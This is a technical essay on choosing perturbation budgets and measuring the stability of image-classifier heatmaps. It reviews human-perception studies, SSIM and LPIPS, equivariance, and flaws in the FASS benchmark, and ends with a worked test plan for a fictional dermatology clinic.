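The usual L∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, and Kamath et al. and Huang et al. both used it to test heatmaps. For at least a fifth of the digits, this budget allows changes that make people read the image as a different digit. A search for heatmap changes could produce such an image, though it won't necessarily do so.

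Requiring the same predicted class does not reliably exclude these images. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier proven to label 87 per cent of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, it returned the original label 96 times but agreed with the people only 63 per cent of the time (60 in the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where the change has made that label wrong.

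Suppose a perturbation makes people read a 3 as a 5, but the model still predicts 3. If the model ignores the altered strokes, an unchanged heatmap correctly shows the evidence the model used, and the fault is in the model. Perfect stability at 0.3 or 0.4 can therefore be a sign that the model overlooks real changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained to resist attacks overlooked such changes more often. When perturbations of size 0.3 changed how people read the image, an ordinary network agreed with the people in 33 per cent of cases, and a network trained against L∞ attacks of that size agreed in none.

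They also prove that a better distance measure can't fully solve the problem. An ideal measure would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification task. A budget in any norm or perceptual distance will therefore wrongly include or exclude some images.

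### Photographs at the usual budgets

Digits are a special case because models can resist very large changes to them. For photographs, the budget at which people's labels change depends on how the tester searches. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered 224 × 224 photographs of animals within an L2 budget of 30, which is about 20 grey levels per value if spread evenly. Online workers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories. Their answers hardly changed when an ordinary ResNet-50 guided the search, but about 90 per cent no longer matched the original category when an adversarially trained version guided it. The changes could also steer workers towards a chosen animal 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

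The same ε can thus be harmless for one model and too large for another. Gaziv and colleagues searched for changes in the category rather than the heatmap, so their result applies to explanations only by analogy. But it suggests that a worst-case comparison at large budgets may be unfair to an adversarially trained model, because the search is more likely to find images whose content has changed when it targets such a model.

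Even a budget of 8/255 can be too large for small images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) attacked a very robust classifier at that budget on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier misclassified 2,629 of them. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the misclassified images. The study classed 727 as invalid because too few of the four recognised the original object. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the classifier. All three people were members of the research team, so the count is rough. A test that requires the prediction to stay the same would have excluded these images, but they contradict the usual assumption that 8/255 never changes the true class of a CIFAR-10 image.

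### Measuring whether people can see a change

Testers can estimate visibility with a formula or ask viewers. SSIM works on pictures just as it does on heatmaps. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compares them inside a neural network trained on another task:

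d(x, x′) = Σ_l (average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (a_l − a′_l)‖²)

Here a_l and a′_l are the two pictures' activations in layer l at the same position, each scaled to length 1. The weights w_l set how much each channel counts, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to people's judgements.

People saw a small patch of a picture with two distorted copies and chose the copy they thought was closer to the original. The next table gives each measure's average agreement with their answers, before any weights are fitted for the networks.

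| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| Features from AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG | 68.9%, 68.6% and 67.0% |
| L2 distance | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| Guessing | 50% |

SSIM did no better than plain L2 distance. It covered just over half the gap between the score from guessing and the score of another person, while the networks covered 71 to 79 per cent. A measure that always picked the majority's choice would score higher than another person. Pairs of patches generally contained some blur when SSIM rated them as close but BiGAN, another network in the study, rated them as far apart. That matters for medical images, where blur can remove a faint edge.

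These results concern which of two changes is larger, but a budget needs an absolute cut-off, and the evidence for using LPIPS to set one is weaker. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) compared people and LPIPS on the same matching task with generated images. Both ranked the networks used to generate the images similarly, but their scores differed widely. For one network, people scored 39 per cent and LPIPS 4 per cent, and for another, people scored 82 per cent and LPIPS 54 per cent.

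A blind comparison directly tests whether people can see a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues also showed people two patches in succession, for one second each, and asked whether they were the same. As a check, they included 32 identical pairs for every 8 with obvious noise. People called 70.4 per cent of these check pairs the same, although 80 per cent were identical, so they must have reported a difference in at least 12 per cent of the identical pairs. Without such controls, a tester would count these false alarms as visible changes. The patches measured only 64 × 64 pixels, and what people notice in one second is weak evidence of what a radiologist would notice after zooming in.

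A careful viewer test needs many participants. The design in *How Real Is Real?* (2024) screens them for colour vision and comprehension, and requires at least ten ratings of each of 6,000 pictures. That takes 600 people for every combination of attack and model.

### Tested or asserted

Studies of attacks on explanations often call their changes imperceptible without testing this on viewers. Dombrowski and colleagues supported their claim with image-similarity measures and their own visual inspection. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) calls the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues imperceptible at 8 grey levels. Mouton and colleagues write that their altered images would look unchanged to a trained radiologist, but report no test with one. These claims may well be true at these budgets. However, *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) warns that visible artefacts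 appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks. It studied how 35 participants perceived such artefacts.

In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could tell that pictures had been altered. Their explanations are lists of features that a class should share with other classes, and a check flags any prediction that doesn't match its list. On CIFAR-10, changing only the predicted class took an average L2 change of 0.31, and people correctly judged whether such pictures had been altered 49.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Changing the class and the list together took 5.31, and people spotted 85 per cent of those pictures. Fooling this check therefore required changes that people could usually see. The result does not transfer to heatmaps, which Ghorbani and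 colleagues could move within 8/255, so invisibility needs testing separately for each kind of attack.

### Does an SSIM of 0.85 protect a lesion?

*VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) tries a grid of settings for each kind of perturbation and keeps those that give an SSIM of at least 0.85 and lower the model's ordinary performance by less than 10 per cent. The perturbations include Gaussian noise, interference fringes, messages hidden in the lowest bit of each pixel, and between 5 and 20 arrows drawn on the image. The paper tests models that answer questions about chest X-rays, not explanations, but someone testing heatmaps could easily use the same procedure.

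The paper says that its SSIM threshold ensures the changes are imperceptible, but it reports no test with viewers. One of the changes draws arrows across an X-ray, which are plainly visible. Another turns the lowest bit of every pixel into pure black or white, which would replace most of the X-ray with speckle. The paper also states the threshold inconsistently: one passage requires an SSIM of at least 0.85, and a later one requires at most 0.85, which would select the stronger changes and reject the weaker ones.

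Even with the first rule, the threshold gives a small lesion almost no protection, because SSIM averages over the whole image. With the usual 11 × 11 window, the three-pixel nodule from the earlier X-ray example touches 169 of the 45,796 windows in a 224 × 224 image. If erasing it lowered the similarity in all of them to zero, the average would still be 0.996. An average of 0.85 allows zero similarity in 15 per cent of the windows, which is enough to erase a square about 72 pixels wide, or 11 cm on a chest 35 cm wide.

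Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that the threshold may need adjusting for other equipment and that human validation could help. For a test of explanations, the lowest SSIM in any window that touches the lesion would be more informative than the average. Better still, radiologists could say whether they see a nodule in each image without knowing which images were altered. If an expert has outlined the lesion, the tester can also keep the pixels inside the outline unchanged at every ε, although a strong change to the surroundings could still make the lesion harder to see.

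### Staying near real images

Heavy noise can leave the label unchanged and still make an image unlike anything the model was trained on. This is usually described using the data-manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) notes that little is known about how models behave away from that surface, so instability in a heatmap there may not indicate instability on ordinary images. The paper also cites work showing that someone could build a biased model that recognises LIME's artificial queries and behaves fairly only on those, so results for unnatural inputs can differ completely from results for real ones.

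Some methods try to keep the perturbed inputs realistic. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) generates neighbours close to the observed data, drops those that change the predicted class, and averages how similar the remaining neighbours' explanations are to the original's. It warns that the method used to generate neighbours can strongly influence the result. *xGEMs* (2018) trains a generative model and moves through its latent space until the classifier's label changes. A stability test could use the images generated before that change and measure its budget as distance in the latent space.

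However, nobody has an exact description of the surface. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto (2024) makes the related point that one robustness score requires knowing how the data arose, which is seldom possible for real datasets. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that even perturbations designed to look natural may fall outside the model's distribution. A generator that has seen few small nodules may also fail in the opposite way, by smoothing one away and returning a realistic X-ray of a healthy lung.

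The main objection to this approach is that deployed models also meet unusual inputs. Scans arrive with wrong settings, markers and interference fringes, and users have most reason to consult a heatmap when a picture looks odd. In Mouton and colleagues' tests of predictions on retinal scans, artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and compression lowered an ordinary classifier's balanced accuracy from 82.9 to 27.7 per cent. An adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell only from 72.6 to 60.9 per cent. A test confined to clean, typical scans would have favoured the ordinary classifier.

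Tests on realistic images and tests on unusual ones are both worth running, but a single average over the two would be hard to interpret. When an image is realistic and its evidence is intact, a heatmap that moves suggests a problem with the explanation or the model. On unusual images, the model's answer may be unreliable, and a stable heatmap could make that answer look more trustworthy than it is. The tester therefore needs to report accuracy alongside stability for the unusual images and say where they came from.

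## Noise, compression, lighting and movement: what each kind of change tests

A test that includes blur, noise and compression needs a strength for each, and the strengths come in different units. Liu and colleagues write every common change as a function P(x, k), where x is the picture and k sets the strength. k is a quality factor for JPEG compression, a standard deviation for Gaussian noise, and a pair of numbers (density and frequency) for fog. A budget for each kind of change is a range of k.

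| Change | Real process it imitates | Unit of severity | Explanations it stresses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Sensor noise, especially in dim light | Standard deviation σ on a stated pixel scale | Gradient maps, which respond to pixel-level detail |
| Blur | Poor focus, or movement during the exposure | Radius or streak length in pixels | Maps of fine texture, and LIME, whose superpixels follow edges |
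| JPEG compression | Storage and transmission | Quality factor, where lower means stronger | Pixel-level maps and superpixels, because compression adds edges between 8 × 8 blocks |
| Brightness and contrast | Exposure, lighting, scanner settings | A factor such as ×1.5, or added grey levels | Methods that multiply by pixel values or use a fixed reference image |
| Occlusion | Labels, instruments or objects in front | Share of the picture covered, with position and fill colour | LIME and other methods that hide parts of the picture themselves |
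| Rotation and translation | A hand-held camera, patient position, cropping | Degrees; pixels or share of the width | Coarse maps, whose grid stays put when the object moves |

The last column follows mainly from how the methods work. For example, if a lighting change multiplies every pixel by 1.5 and the gradient stays the same, every gradient × input score is also multiplied by 1.5 and the pattern doesn't change. Adding a constant to every pixel does change the pattern, as Kindermans and colleagues found, so the same method can pass one "brightness" test and fail another.

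Occlusion needs the most care, because covering the lesion in a medical image removes the evidence for the diagnosis. A stability test should block only parts of the image that the model doesn't use, but it is hard to be sure which parts those are.

### Three ways to match severity

Is a rotation of 15 degrees a bigger change than noise with σ = 0.15? The answer depends on the yardstick. Suppose a 224 × 224 colour picture has an average pixel value of 0.4 on a 0–1 scale and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring clipping, each of these changes then has an L2 length of about 58:

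- Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15
- brightness multiplied by 1.34
- contrast cut to a quarter
- a black square of 75 × 75 pixels, or 11 per cent of the picture
- a shift far enough that values typically differ by 0.15 from those they replace

These five changes count as equal when matched by L2 distance, even though the black square could hide a whole tumour and the brighter picture keeps nearly all its content. The L2 distance a shift produces also depends on the picture, so a tester could not say in advance how far a picture may be shifted.

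Matching by visibility means setting the strength of each type of change so that viewers notice them all equally often. This would allow fairly large shifts and lighting changes, which people miss unless they see both versions together, but only a little noise, which is immediately visible in a clear sky. This method is appropriate when the concern is that two apparently identical pictures received different heatmaps. The matched strengths depend on the screen, the viewing time and whether the viewer can switch between the two pictures.

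Matching perturbations by prediction loss means choosing strengths that change the model's answer equally often, but those strengths then differ from model to model. In the benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, ResNet-50 kept its predicted class for 58.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures after a rotation of 15 degrees, while ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, did so for only 35.7 per cent. With noise of σ = 0.15, the figures were 70.1 and 73.0 per cent. A tester who wanted 70 per cent retention under rotation would have to reduce the angle for both models, and much further for the transformer. The transformer's heatmaps might then look more stable only because its pictures had been rotated less. Even at equal retention rates, the pictures that keep their predicted class may differ between model families, so the selection effect remains.

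Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar instead picked strengths meant to approximate deployment, such as a 15-degree rotation for a hand-held camera and a 20-pixel shift for jitter in an object detector's bounding boxes. This approach is the most useful for someone deploying the system if the strengths come from measurements, but they cite none. Comparisons between types of change also hold only at the chosen strengths. If a 15-degree rotation does more damage than noise with σ = 0.15, typical rotation may be worse than typical noise, but that doesn't show that rotation is worse in general, since a 1-degree rotation might do almost nothing.

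Testing a range of strengths can take only a few settings. Liu and colleagues measured how widely a CLIP model's embeddings spread under JPEG compression. Five equally spaced quality factors gave nearly the full spread, whereas randomly chosen ones took at least 20. Their measure depends mostly on the extremes of the range, though, so a stability curve with a sudden drop in the middle might need more points around the drop.

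### Invariance and equivariance

Noise, compression and lighting changes don't move objects, so an ideal heatmap should stay in place too. When an object moves, the heatmap should move with it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) defines both requirements precisely. T denotes a transformation, such as a shift of 20 pixels to the left.

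- A model f is invariant under T if f(Tx) = f(x) for every picture x. The answer stays the same.
- A heatmap method E is equivariant under T if E(Tx) = T E(x) for every x. Moving the picture moves the heatmap in the same way.

If a heatmap were invariant to a shift, with E(Tx) = E(x), it would wrongly keep marking the place the object had left. But some other kinds of explanation should be invariant. A list of the training images that most influenced the model's answer should not change when the object moves.

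For plain gradients, equivariance follows from the model's invariance if T only rearranges pixels. T is then a permutation matrix, whose inverse is its transpose Tᵀ. Differentiating both sides of f(Tx) = f(x) gives

Tᵀ ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x), and therefore ∇f(Tx) = T ∇f(x).

The second equation is the definition of equivariance. Shifting an image so that pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other only rearranges the pixels, and so does rotating it by 90 degrees. Rotating it by 15 degrees does more than rearrange them, because the new pixels fall between the old ones and the software has to interpolate. A shift that fills the gap with black isn't just a rearrangement either, because it loses the pixels that leave the frame.

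Methods with a reference image also need the reference to stay the same under T. A uniformly black or grey reference meets this condition, but one made of random noise does not, so the map for the shifted picture is based on a slightly different comparison.

Crabbé and van der Schaar score a method by the average cosine similarity between the explanation of a transformed picture, E(Tx), and the transformed explanation of the original, T E(x), over all the transformations in a set. A score of 1 means perfect equivariance. In one test, they applied wrap-around shifts in both directions to 500 Fashion-MNIST pictures, using a network designed to be exactly invariant to them. Any score below 1 in this test is a fault of the explanation, because the model's output doesn't change. GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the picture and a reference, scored below 1 when it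 used random references. So did Feature Permutation, which replaces pixel values with randomly chosen ones. They recommend using a reference that the transformation leaves unchanged.

They also prove that averaging the explanations of all transformed copies makes any method invariant. In their experiments, this improved explanations that report which concepts a picture contains. It would be a mistake for heatmaps, because if a heatmap follows the object perfectly, averaging it over every wrap-around shift gives all pixels the same score, which is the constant heatmap again. Anyone who wants a steadier heatmap has to move each copy's map back before averaging.

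### Moving the heatmap back

Suppose a heatmap marks a square of 20 × 20 pixels, and the square moves with the object when the object shifts 20 pixels to the left. Without alignment, the two heatmaps don't overlap at all, which is the worst possible score. If the tester first shifts the second heatmap back by 20 pixels, they overlap completely. If the marked square were 60 pixels wide, two thirds of the marked pixels would overlap even without alignment. The unaligned score depends on the object's size, even though the explanation correctly followed the object in both cases.

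The aligned comparison is D(E(x), T⁻¹E(Tx)), where T⁻¹ undoes the movement. Pixels that left the frame have no counterpart, so the tester has to drop them from both maps before choosing the top k. Rotating a heatmap back requires interpolation, which blurs it slightly. Rotating the original heatmap forwards and back before the comparison gives both maps a similar blur.

Aligning the heatmaps can't remove the effect of a coarse grid. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's cells are 32 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel shift moves the object by five eighths of a cell and changes how the scores are divided among the cells. A 32-pixel shift moves everything by exactly one cell, apart from effects at the border. Running both shifts takes little compute, and if the aligned heatmaps agree better at 32 pixels than at 20, the grid is causing part of the instability. For ViT-B/16, whose patches are 16 pixels wide, the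 equivalent test compares shifts of 16 and 20 pixels.

### Nearly invariant models

Few classifiers are exactly invariant, and a small departure from invariance can greatly affect their explanations. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the layer that averages over positions with one that keeps every position separate, then trained the network on randomly shifted pictures. Its predictions were still almost invariant, but its heatmaps became much less equivariant. They also trained networks built to be nearly invariant to rotations and reflections on CIFAR-100 and STL10, two more sets of small photographs. During training, the equivariance of the gradients fell sharply while the predictions stayed almost invariant.

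A gradient measures the slope of the model's output, which can change a lot even when the output barely changes. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000z) to a smooth function of z changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. So if a heatmap fails to follow an object, the model may be the cause, even when its confidence barely changes.

### FASS: five changes at one strength each

The broadest comparison of perturbation families for heatmaps is the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS) by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, from April 2026. It applies five changes:

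- a rotation of 15 degrees
- a horizontal shift of 20 pixels
- brightness multiplied by 1.5
- Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15
- JPEG compression at quality 40

Black fills the areas that the two movements leave empty. The explanation methods are Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME. The models are ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet. There are 40,000 images from ImageNet, 10,000 from CIFAR-10 (enlarged to 224 × 224), and up to 30,000 from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

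For each pair that keeps its top class, the benchmark averages three measures. One is SSIM. Another is Spearman's correlation, rescaled so that 0.5 means unrelated orders. The last is the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 entries, which divides the number of entries in both top sets by the number in either. The main results are:

| Method | SSIM, ImageNet | Rescaled Spearman, ImageNet | Top-100 overlap, ImageNet | Average, ImageNet | Average, CIFAR-10 | Average, COCO |
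|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

The rescaling makes the lower rows look better than they are. LIME's 0.582 corresponds to an ordinary Spearman correlation of only 0.16, and Integrated Gradients' 0.603 to 0.21. A correlation of 0.16 is close to none, though Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar read LIME's figure as a sign that the relative ranking of its features is comparatively well preserved. Unrelated rankings still score 0.5, which adds 0.167 to the average score.

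GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients score alike because, with the same fixed reference, GradientSHAP estimates the Integrated Gradients map from random points along the path. Its slightly lower scores may therefore be sampling noise. LIME is also random, and the benchmark doesn't report how much its results vary between runs.

### Retention figures that conflict

The supplement gives the share of pictures that kept their predicted class, in per cent:

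| Model | ImageNet, rotation | ImageNet, noise | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, noise | COCO, rotation | COCO, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 37.2 | 26.9 | 88.1 | 74.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.4 | 70.5 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 51.7 | 90.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 68.3 | 71.3 | 45.3 | 11.6 | 46.1 | 62.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 35.7 | 73.0 | 36.1 | 29.2 | 45.4 | 76.7 |

Translation, brightness and JPEG compression were below 0.1 per cent in 32 of their 36 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were translation (0.6 per cent) and brightness (9.0 per cent) for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and JPEG compression for ResNet-50 (11.7 per cent) and ViT-B/16 (0.3 per cent) on COCO.

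The paper's summary tables don't agree with these figures or with each other. One table gives ImageNet an average retention of 63.3 per cent across perturbations, but that is the mean for rotation and noise alone. The average over all five perturbations is about 25 per cent. It could not be 63.3 per cent, because another table lists the highest retention for each perturbation on any dataset, and those five maxima average only 40.8 per cent. The 11.5 per cent reported for CIFAR-10 does cover all five perturbations, so the two published averages are not comparable.

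The summary by perturbation has a different fault. It gives rotation a mean of 30.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 27.5, exactly the figures you get by entering the four ImageNet values as zero. This looks like a mistake in compiling the table. With the supplement's values, the mean is 49.3. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also state that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, but 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures is only 10. The version on the workshop's site has the same tables, uncorrected.

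The near-zero rates are hard to believe. If more than 99.9 per cent of predictions change, a classifier that was right 80 per cent of the time can be right at most about 20 per cent of the time afterwards. Ordinary corruptions usually reduce accuracy far less. Liu and colleagues found that glass blur, which distorts a picture as frosted glass would, lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based ImageNet classifier by 9.4 per cent. This is only a rough check, because they used a different model and a different kind of change.

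A software error seems more likely to explain the result for translation than the black border, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest as the cause. Rotating a 224 × 224 picture by 15 degrees blackens about 10.1 per cent of it, more than the 8.9 per cent blackened by a shift of 20 pixels, yet rotation left up to 68 per cent of ImageNet predictions unchanged. If the code had compared the predictions for two unrelated pictures, for example, they would have agreed about 0.1 per cent of the time with 1,000 evenly used classes. That would fit the ImageNet figures but can't fully explain the COCO ones, because 80 evenly used classes would give 1.25 per cent.

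Another problem with the COCO results is that the benchmark replaces each model's last layer with a new 80-output layer and does no training on COCO. Unless the new weights came from somewhere else, they are random, and the heatmap explains a meaningless output. A random last layer may also give most pictures the same class, which could explain why retention under rotation reached 88.1 per cent. The paper's defence is that the original and altered pictures pass through the same last layer, which keeps the comparison consistent but doesn't make the heatmaps explain object recognition.

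### Do geometric changes destabilise heatmaps most?

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that they do. Their average score is 0.497 for rotation and translation, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for JPEG. Because so few pairs survived the other three changes, they concede that this is mainly a comparison of rotation with noise. Averaging the supplement's scores over the four models gives that comparison directly:

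| Method | ImageNet, rotation | ImageNet, noise | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, noise | COCO, rotation | COCO, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Rotation scores lower than noise in all 16 model-method combinations on ImageNet and 13 of 16 on COCO, but only 7 of 16 on CIFAR-10, so the paper's claim that the pattern holds for all methods and datasets is wrong. The claim also fails for the broader categories, because three of the four methods have slightly higher scores for geometric than for photometric changes on CIFAR-10.

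Almost no data supports ranking JPEG as the gentlest change. Only one condition, ResNet-50 on COCO, kept a sizeable share of pictures under JPEG. In that condition JPEG was more damaging than rotation or noise, with Integrated Gradients scoring 0.405 under JPEG, 0.446 under rotation and 0.606 under noise.

Even the clear ImageNet result may not show unstable explanations, because the benchmark compares the two heatmaps without rotating the second one back. Under a rotation of 15 degrees about the centre, a point at distance r moves by 0.26r. In a 224 × 224 picture, that is about 15 pixels halfway to the edge and 29 at the middle of an edge. Only about 46 of the 50,176 pixels move by less than one pixel. An Integrated Gradients map that followed the picture perfectly would therefore lose nearly all its pixel-by-pixel overlap with the original map. Grad-CAM would lose less, since 15 pixels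 is only about half the width of a cell in its coarser map. The published results are consistent with this explanation. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scores 0.19 lower under rotation than under noise, and Grad-CAM scores 0.12 lower.

The paper acknowledges that geometric changes break the alignment between the two heatmaps, and treats this as an aspect of stability that noise tests miss. But if the score falls even when the explanation behaves correctly, users can't use it to decide whether to trust the explanation. Repeating the rotation test with the second heatmap rotated back would show how much of the gap comes from real instability.

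The black borders may add some real instability. The benchmark normalises the picture after altering it. If the zero reference for Integrated Gradients is the dataset's average colour rather than black, the border is about 2.1 standard deviations below it in the red channel, and the method can assign a score to the empty border. Cropping the original and altered pictures to the area they share before running the model would avoid this.

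### Does stability under one change predict stability under another?

Noise is a fairly good substitute for rotation when choosing between explanation methods. In the Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar supplement, the rotation and noise scores correlate at 0.94 across the 16 combinations of model and method on ImageNet. Grad-CAM ranks first and LIME last under both.

It does much worse for choosing between models. Subtracting each method's own average, so that only differences between models remain, lowers the correlation to about 0.35. With Grad-CAM, ViT-B/16 has the least stable heatmaps of the four models under noise but the second most stable under rotation. Four models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and misalignment affects all the rotation scores.

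These differences between models are not always small. In the supplement, Grad-CAM's noise score on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0.449 with ResNet-50 to 0.645 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a difference of 0.196. Yet the paper gives the largest difference between models within any method as 0.09, less than half the 0.21 gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

Averages like these don't show whether the same pictures fail under both changes. Evidence on that comes from classifiers' predictions rather than heatmaps. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used artificial corruptions to predict which pictures a classifier would get wrong after they were photographed from a screen or a print. They applied nine kinds of corruption at two strengths to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested 44 classifiers. They then ranked the correctly classified pictures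 by the average probability that the classifier still gave the true class.

| Pictures ranked by | Screen failures found in the riskiest 20% | Print failures found in the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Response to corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Response to an equal number of natural transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the unaltered picture | 58% | 36% |

A random fifth of the pictures would contain about 20 per cent of the failures, so the artificial corruptions do carry information about real ones. But most of that information was already in the classifier's confidence, and the ranking missed a third of the screen failures and more than half of the print failures, even though these were the mild recaptures. Giving each picture the scores of another picture from the same class made the ranking worse, which shows that part of the weakness is specific to the individual picture. If heatmaps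 behave similarly, instability under noise would be a reason to examine a picture more closely, but stability under noise would not show that its heatmap is stable under other changes.

Additive noise is also inherently unsuited to detecting some faults. It doesn't move the object, so it can't reveal a heatmap that fails to follow the object when it moves, or one that depends on where the object falls on Grad-CAM's grid. Its random changes average to zero before clipping, so it hardly tests whether a method depends on overall brightness or on the reference image. Noise is useful for a quick first screening of explanation methods, but a claim about rotated, compressed or badly lit pictures needs a test on such pictures.

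## Choosing and reporting a test: a worked plan

Suppose a clinic has a classifier that takes a 224 × 224 photograph of a skin lesion and returns a probability of melanoma. Patients with a probability above 20 per cent go for a biopsy. Dermatologists see a Grad-CAM heatmap for the melanoma logit next to each result, and they want to know how much they can rely on it to stay in place. The clinic and all its figures below, including the test results, are fictional.

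### Start from the claim

According to DFKI, a German AI research centre that keeps a catalogue of evaluation metrics, stability metrics differ mainly in which inputs they count as similar, and the right choice depends on what the metric is used for. The clinic might want to make either of two claims, and each needs its own test.

| | Repeat photographs | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The heatmap marks the same evidence in two photographs of one lesion | Nobody can move the heatmap by secretly altering the file |
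| Kind of change | Rotation, shift, distance, lighting and noise together | Any change to pixel values, with an L∞ limit |
| Budget | The range measured between real repeats | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, counted up to the point where experts notice |
| Search | Random draws | Worst-case search |
| Result | Share of lesions whose heatmap fails | Smallest failing budget for each lesion |

The clinic needs the tampering test if, for instance, patients upload their own photographs to support an insurance claim. It can skip the test if the photographs go straight from its camera to the classifier and the clinic makes no claim about deliberate changes.

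### Measuring how much repeat photographs differ

To set the severity, staff photograph 100 lesions twice in one session, putting the camera down between shots. The tester resizes both pictures to 224 × 224 before measuring, because resizing averages out some of the noise and shrinks every shift. Software then aligns the two pictures and returns the rotation, shift and change in size. To measure the noise, staff photograph a fixed target twice without moving the camera. Both pictures contribute noise, so the tester divides the standard deviation of their difference by √2.

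| Difference (fictional) | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 4° | 12° |
| Shift | 6 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Change in lesion size | 4% | 11% |
| Brightness factor | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Noise σ, 0–1 scale | 0.010 | 0.015 |

To simulate a second photograph of a new lesion, the tester takes the rotation, shift, size and brightness differences from one of the 100 pairs, applies them together and adds noise. Drawing each difference separately would lose combinations that occur in practice, such as when a camera moves closer and casts a shadow. The tester reverses the rotation, shift and size change in the second heatmap before comparing it with the first.

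Without such measurements, researchers can easily pick an arbitrary severity. *Evaluating Explainability* describes consistency in terms of small variations such as patient movement, but its example rotates a mammogram by 50 degrees. In Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, the rotation function defaults to 10 degrees and the shift function to 10 pixels. Those defaults might suit one clinic but be much too large or too small for another.

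Simulated repeats also omit effects such as reflections and poor focus. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested melanoma classifiers on real repeat photographs. For 24 of 79 lesions (30 per cent), the decision differed between photographs of the same lesion. Rotating or flipping the pictures and changing their brightness or contrast changed the decision for only 16 of 101 lesions (16 per cent). The real repeats included different angles and magnifications, so they varied more than two photographs taken in a row would. Still, the gap suggests that simple simulations miss part of the real variation. The clinic should also run its 100 real pairs through the test, as a rough check on the simulation.

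### Finding the upper end for tampering

For the tampering claim, the tester searches for perturbations at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, saves each altered picture as an 8-bit file and computes the heatmap from the reloaded file. At a budget of 0, the tester computes the heatmap twice to measure re-run variation, which should be close to zero for Grad-CAM.

Dermatologists then compare pairs of pictures without knowing which pairs contain an altered one. They can zoom in, and they say whether both pictures in a pair show the same lesion features. The altered pictures have to come from the search, since random noise of the same size may look different.

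| Pairs shown (fictional) | Judged different |
|---|---|
| Identical pictures | 3 of 60 |
| Altered by up to 4 grey levels | 2 of 60 |
| Altered by up to 8 grey levels | 3 of 60 |
| Altered by up to 16 grey levels | 19 of 60 |

The experts reported differences at 8 grey levels no more often than in identical pictures, so the clinic sets 8 as the upper limit. This limit is rough because, with 3 reports in 60 pairs, the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent. The clinic still publishes the result at 16 grey levels, but counts a moved heatmap there as a failure only if the experts see no change in that particular picture.

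### What to fix before seeing any results

The tester uses only the 100 pilot lesions to choose the prediction rule, the comparison measures and the failure threshold, and writes these choices down. The test lesions come from other patients.

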